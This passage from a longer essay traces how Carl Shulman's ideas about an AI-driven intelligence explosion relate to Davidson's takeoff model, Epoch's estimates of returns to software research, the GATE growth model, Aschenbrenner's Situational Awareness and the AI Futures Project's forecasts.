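Davidson's illustration of research after AGI is also much like Shulman's picture of hundreds of millions of AI researchers. Davidson supposed that 20,000 people take two years to double the quality of software, which is 40,000 years of work, and that a doubling will take 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives. A developer that trained AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could then run about 100 million copies on a tenth of those computers. The copies would do the four million years of work needed for a doubling in about two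 weeks, although Davidson estimated about a month.

Davidson's acknowledgement shows that Shulman introduced him to many of the core ideas, but not that Shulman was the first to think of them. Davidson described his report as a quantitative framework for ideas in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which had already discussed how chips would improve faster if the researchers themselves ran on chips. The equation linking research to progress is standard in economics.

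Davidson took the task-by-task treatment of automation from economists, including Philippe Aghion and Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued with Shulman about brain emulations in 2008. Davidson chose this approach because it shows how far automation has gone at each point and how much the unautomated tasks still matter. He had studied these economists' models, and many others, for a 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive growth (at least 30 per cent a year). Shulman had also discussed partial automation and bottlenecks with Patel, but in words and single examples. Davidson put a number on the strength of the bottlenecks and used probability distributions for the uncertain inputs. Shulman may have suggested some of this privately, but Davidson doesn't say so in the acknowledgement.

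In a list of AI's advantages over human researchers, Davidson writes that "Paul and Carl", evidently Christiano and Shulman, think AI could run 1,000 times faster than people. He counted this as only a tenfold gain over having 1,000 people work at normal speed. People working side by side partly duplicate one another's efforts, and Davidson's rough guess was that 1,000 of them achieve only about 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times as much as one person. A single researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster avoids that loss. Davidson was putting a number on the difficulty of replacing time with staff, which Shulman tended to play down. That number turned out to be one of the inputs that most affected the length of takeoff.

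The model covers much less of Shulman's argument about the physical economy. It has no robots, and technology outside computing improves at a fixed pace however capable AI becomes. As a result, physical equipment takes many decades to reach a doubling time of one year. Davidson, whose own view on this is closer to Shulman's than his model is, called this unrealistically slow. He expected that billions of AGIs would much sooner design factories that could copy themselves within a year.

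### Would a shortage of computation stall the explosion?

An explosion driven by software alone requires returns above one when AI takes over the research. Davidson first estimated these returns from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to run a program at a fixed level of accuracy fell 18-fold, while the number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19 per cent a year. These figures give returns of 2.9.

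He then lowered the figure step by step. Research on this problem had probably grown faster than the field as a whole, which brought returns down to 2.2. Some of the gains may have come from a single change, when computation became expensive enough for researchers to care about saving it, and removing those gains left 1.7. Finally, returns should fall as software approaches its limits, and he guessed that they would drop by a third before AGI, to 1.1. Because that is so close to one, he gave about even odds to an explosion based on efficiency alone.

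But researchers also make AI more capable, and Davidson thought this mattered more than making the same AI run on less compute. When he included capability gains, his estimate of returns rose to about three and his probability of an explosion to about 85 per cent. This large adjustment depends more on loose analogies, such as one to the relation between brain size and productivity in people, than on direct measurement.

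The main objection, which Shulman had raised himself, is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and its supply was growing throughout the period the data cover. If half of the past progress in image recognition depended on that growth, the original estimate of 2.9 falls to 1.45 before the other deductions, which would bring it well below one.

Davidson replied that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If every program needs half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Computing power then becomes a bottleneck only if each doubling of efficiency needs more than twice as many experiments as the last, which he thought unlikely. But this argument is much weaker for improvements in capability, because testing a more capable system may take as much computation as testing its predecessor, or more. He suggested that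 AI researchers could then use smaller models, judge a training run by its first steps, or rely more on theory. These suggestions are reasonable, but he had no data on how much computation they would save. He expected the need for experiments to slow progress eventually, perhaps after software had improved about a hundredfold, and lowered his probability of an explosion to 70 per cent.

Davidson credits Christiano with a related worry, that new algorithms may be better mainly because they suit larger computers. If so, progress would slow once the supply of computing power stopped growing. Christiano and Shulman commissioned a test of this that ran two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, with both small and large amounts of computation. If the worry were justified, the newer program's advantage should have been greater with more computation.

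The result depends on how one measures the advantage. In Elo points, the standard rating of chess strength, Stockfish led by about 1,000 with the smaller amount of computation and about 800 with the larger, which suggests its advantage did not come from better hardware. But Stockfish could match Fritz with about 100 times less computation at the smaller scale and about 500 times less at the larger, which suggests the opposite. The test is also a poor guide to what experiments in AI research require, since it compared finished chess programs and not the work that produced them. Davidson lowered his probability only slightly, to about 65 per cent, and expected an explosion to improve software by a factor of 100 to 1,000 before it began to slow.

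Even if a shortage of computing power keeps returns below one, progress could still be fast at first, because AGI would bring a sudden and enormous increase in research effort. In Davidson's example, returns have fallen to 0.5 and the latest doubling of software took one week. The next four doublings take two, four, eight and 16 weeks, so software improves 16-fold in 30 weeks.

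## What did Epoch and Leopold Aschenbrenner take from this line of work?

Epoch is a research group that measures trends in AI, such as growth in spending and computing power. Its staff programmed Davidson's takeoff model, so they worked closely with ideas that Davidson credits to Shulman. Shulman in turn relied on Epoch's data when he explained the intelligence explosion in public.

### Epoch's figures in Shulman's argument

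In June 2023 Shulman told Patel that, on Epoch's figures, the computation a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years and training budgets were doubling about every six months. Better algorithms were also doubling effective compute in under a year, so the three trends together imply that effective compute was growing more than elevenfold a year. Of the three, spending had departed most from the past.

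The 2023 figures for hardware and budgets alone imply that the computation in the largest training runs was growing about 5.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts this growth at fivefold, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six, so the 2023 figures have held up. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. That rate is the better guide to how many AI researchers companies could run, since these AIs could use every suitable chip. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts algorithmic progress at three- to fourfold a year, or a doubling every six to eight months.

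Shulman cited *Are models getting harder to find?*, a study by Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators, to support his claim that effective compute grows much faster than the research workforce. Besiroglu, who later worked at Epoch, applied Bloom and colleagues' method to machine learning and measured research effort by papers, citations and company employment. Shulman did not claim to have contributed to the study.

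Epoch's later estimates of the returns to software research are less favourable to an explosion. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of software, *E* is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra effort achieves more. The returns to research are λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, the same threshold as in Shulman's chip example.

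The best data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it improves play. Epoch converted those gains into equivalent amounts of computation and used the number of tests to measure effort. It estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last, but the margin of error includes values above one.

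Epoch's median estimates of returns were above one in four other fields, including image recognition. Each estimate uses a single average growth rate, and none rules out returns below one. Epoch gave more weight to chess because the data were better, although improving a mature chess program may be a poor model for AI research. Epoch credited Cotra and Davidson for terms and ideas in this work and did not mention Shulman.

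### The review of explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the economic arguments, Epoch researchers Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) thank Shulman, Davidson and seven other people for "helpful feedback". Their reference list contains nothing by Shulman. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the work.

The review asks whether AI that could replace human labour would make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year or more. Its first argument is that a growing economy could buy more workers as well as more machines. Growth would then accelerate whenever

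r + d > 1

where *r* is the returns to research across the whole economy and *d* describes what happens when all the physical inputs grow. If doubling them doubles output, *d* is one. Bloom and colleagues' data put *r* at only about 0.32 for the United States, so *d* must be above 0.68, which Erdil and Besiroglu think likely. Acceleration across the economy therefore needs much less from research than an explosion in software alone does, since growth in the physical inputs does most of the work.

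The second argument does not need any technological progress. Using 2023 prices and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity. An economy could then grow by 30 per cent a year if it saved at least 20 per cent of its output, which Western countries have often done. The calculation leaves out robots, and it depends heavily on Carlsmith's estimate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as he estimated, the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast.

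Their third argument is that automating most tasks could cause a sudden jump in output. If people still had to do a tenth of all tasks, output could rise about 100-fold under one plausible assumption about how much those tasks limit total output. But this would require an enormous number of AI workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million.

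That number would add little to a world workforce of billions, but it would still be thousands of times the number of people doing AI research, which Shulman estimated at thousands or tens of thousands. The hardware limit therefore somewhat supports his view that AI could transform AI research before it transforms the economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged none likely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They took regulation, slow automation and shortages of land or energy most seriously, giving each a 10 to 33 per cent chance of preventing it. Overall, they thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do most or all human work.

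Erdil and Besiroglu credited other people for several arguments similar to Shulman's. They cited Davidson's 2021 report and a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek for the argument about increasing returns, and Holden Karnofsky for an earlier argument about digital workers. They thanked Shulman for commenting on the review, but this doesn't show that he supplied any of its ideas.

### How GATE connects output to investment

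Two years later, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) built *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Davidson had largely guessed how spending on AI would rise, but GATE calculates how much an economy would choose to invest based on what the investment would produce.

The model works as a loop:

1. The economy spends part of its output on chips, and on research into better hardware and software. This increases effective compute.
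2. Effective compute used for training determines what share of tasks AI can do. Effective compute used to run AI determines how many digital workers are available to do them.
3. Digital workers, people and equipment produce output. A larger output leaves more to invest, and the prospect of further automation makes investment in AI more attractive.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and invest each year to maximize the total value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do, so it spends heavily on chips before they pay off. Real investors don't know this, so Erdil and colleagues added an optional version in which the planner is uncertain and learns from results. Another option makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when others share the benefits.

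Expanding the stock of chips or equipment quickly also costs more than expanding it slowly, which slows the loop. On the other hand, the model leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI and treats the set of tasks in the economy as fixed.

This loop resembles Shulman's argument that AI could remove the shortage of workers that now limits investment. But *GATE* does not acknowledge him. Its twelve named advisers include the economists Tyler Cowen and Chad Jones and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and its references include none of Shulman's work. Erdil and colleagues said that Moravec and Cotra inspired their way of linking computation to automation. Some of Shulman's ideas could also have reached them through Davidson's report, which they cited, but they did not say that any had.

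### The case for broad automation

Epoch AI disagrees most clearly with Shulman about where AI will have its first large effects. In its essay on broad automation, Epoch argues against the view that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research. It attributes versions of that view to Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who run three of the leading AI companies, but does not name Shulman.

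Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch estimated that private and public research accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so AI that could do any job would create most of its value outside research.

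Epoch also thinks that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. It examined a standard list of 14 tasks for medical scientists and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples, operating equipment and supervising studies. AI that could do the whole job could already do many jobs that are more routine, so Epoch expects widespread, visible disruption to employment before any explosion in science.

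Neither point weakens Shulman's argument much. It requires that AI companies have a reason to automate their own research and that this research have high enough returns, but research doesn't have to be the most valuable use of AI across the economy. Medical science is also a weak comparison, because AI researchers work mostly with code and computers.

Epoch's more relevant objection is that AI research needs computing power for experiments, a bottleneck Davidson also considered. If researchers can replace computing power only as easily as workers replace equipment in American factories, a software explosion would stall before software had improved tenfold. Epoch acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of how easily researchers can replace computing power in AI research. But it still considers a software explosion unlikely, partly because software has improved fastest in the field where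 computing power for experiments has grown fastest.

Epoch and Shulman largely agree about the wider economy. Both expect growth to accelerate when AI can replace labour in general, and Epoch suggests that growth could become ten or more times faster than it is today. Shulman also shared some of Epoch's doubt about an intelligence explosion driven by software progress alone.

Erdil and Besiroglu later left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode with both of them, they consider an intelligence explosion implausible and expect AGI in 2045 or later. They do expect the economy to double every year or two eventually, so they accept much of Shulman's account of rapid economic growth while rejecting the intelligence explosion that precedes it.

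### Aschenbrenner's debt to Shulman

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, gives Shulman the strongest acknowledgement outside Davidson's report. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024, he thanks Shulman and eight other named people for "formative discussions". One of them is Patel, who had interviewed Shulman for eight hours the year before. The phrase "formative discussions" suggests more than comments on a draft, but Aschenbrenner does not say what he learned from whom. He describes his material as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

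Aschenbrenner also encountered these ideas through Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. It thanks him for feedback, so he knew at least part of Davidson's argument by early 2023.

Aschenbrenner begins his own argument by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in effective compute. More computation and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. He then adds gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. One example is turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and carry out long tasks.

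Aschenbrenner compares the language model GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a bright high-school student. If the trends continued, he expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027. AI might then be able to do the work of an AI researcher. To show how often people underestimate such trends, he cites MATH, a test of competition mathematics. The best models scored about 5 per cent in 2021. A year later they scored 50 per cent, far above what professional forecasters had predicted, and by 2024 they scored over 90 per cent.

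The hardest step to justify in Aschenbrenner's argument is the conversion from computation to ability. Cotra estimated how much computation training would require, while Aschenbrenner extends a comparison with schoolchildren that he calls flawed. He could be right about every trend in computation and still be wrong about how much ability the next jump would add.

From there the argument closely follows the one Shulman gave Patel. Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Shulman also described the research workforce growing from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, but his figure is the equivalent number of existing researchers, while Aschenbrenner's, like the one in Davidson's example, is a number of AI systems.

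Aschenbrenner knew Shulman and was familiar with Davidson's report, so the resemblance can't show which of them he drew on. He could also have worked out a similar number himself from the supply of chips.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of how far software could improve is higher than Davidson's. A decade of progress at the rate he assumes would be at least a 100,000-fold improvement. Davidson's range was 100- to 1,000-fold, and Epoch's comparison with factories gives less than tenfold. These estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how much research AI could do without more computing power for experiments.

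Other parts of *Situational Awareness* have not been traced to Shulman, and the acknowledgement does not connect him with them. One is the date of 2027, which is far more specific than the 20-year range Shulman gave in 2024. Another is the essay's national security programme, in which Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies must protect their secrets from China, that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, and that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

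### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts stand in late 2026

The forecasts about inputs have done well. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in four years. His rounded rates give only 10,000-fold, so he must have expected somewhat faster growth. Epoch's more recent estimates are that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to fourfold. At those rates, effective compute would grow between about 50,000-fold and 160,000-fold in four years.

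He also wrote that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, which has proved right in mathematics and programming. His other dates, the end of 2027 for AI to match an AI researcher and the end of 2028 for the government project, have not yet arrived.

Some forecasters with similar views had moved to later dates by the end of 2025. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. The group's earlier model put a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming faster and more cheaply than its best staff, in 2027 or 2028. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, moved the date to about 2032. The largest reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before it could automate all coding. That forecast is now a year old, and it concerns a more demanding milestone than Aschenbrenner's.

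### The AI Futures Project's account of earlier models

The AI Futures Project also describes the models that came before its own. It starts with Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who all predicted human-level AI from the computing power of the brain. It then covers Cotra's forecast, Davidson's model and GATE. The project says that with newer data, Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE gives 2034.

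The project cites Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Davidson and Houlden on what happens after AI can do all AI research. Its own model relies less on comparisons with the brain. It extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organization METR, and treats "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, as a separate ability.

The project's earlier model was closer to Shulman's reasoning. It used the formula from the chip example to set how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take. The formula follows from the definition of returns to research, so using it doesn't show that the project drew on his work. The project put the returns to research at between 1.56 and 2.77, which overlaps with the range Shulman's remarks on software imply.

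In the newer model's median case, improvements in research taste alone would not cause an explosion, because each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Doublings do get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, though.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two forecasters who give their personal views alongside the model, commented on Davidson's report. This exposed them early to ideas Davidson had learned from Shulman. The AI Futures Project does not name Shulman in its account.
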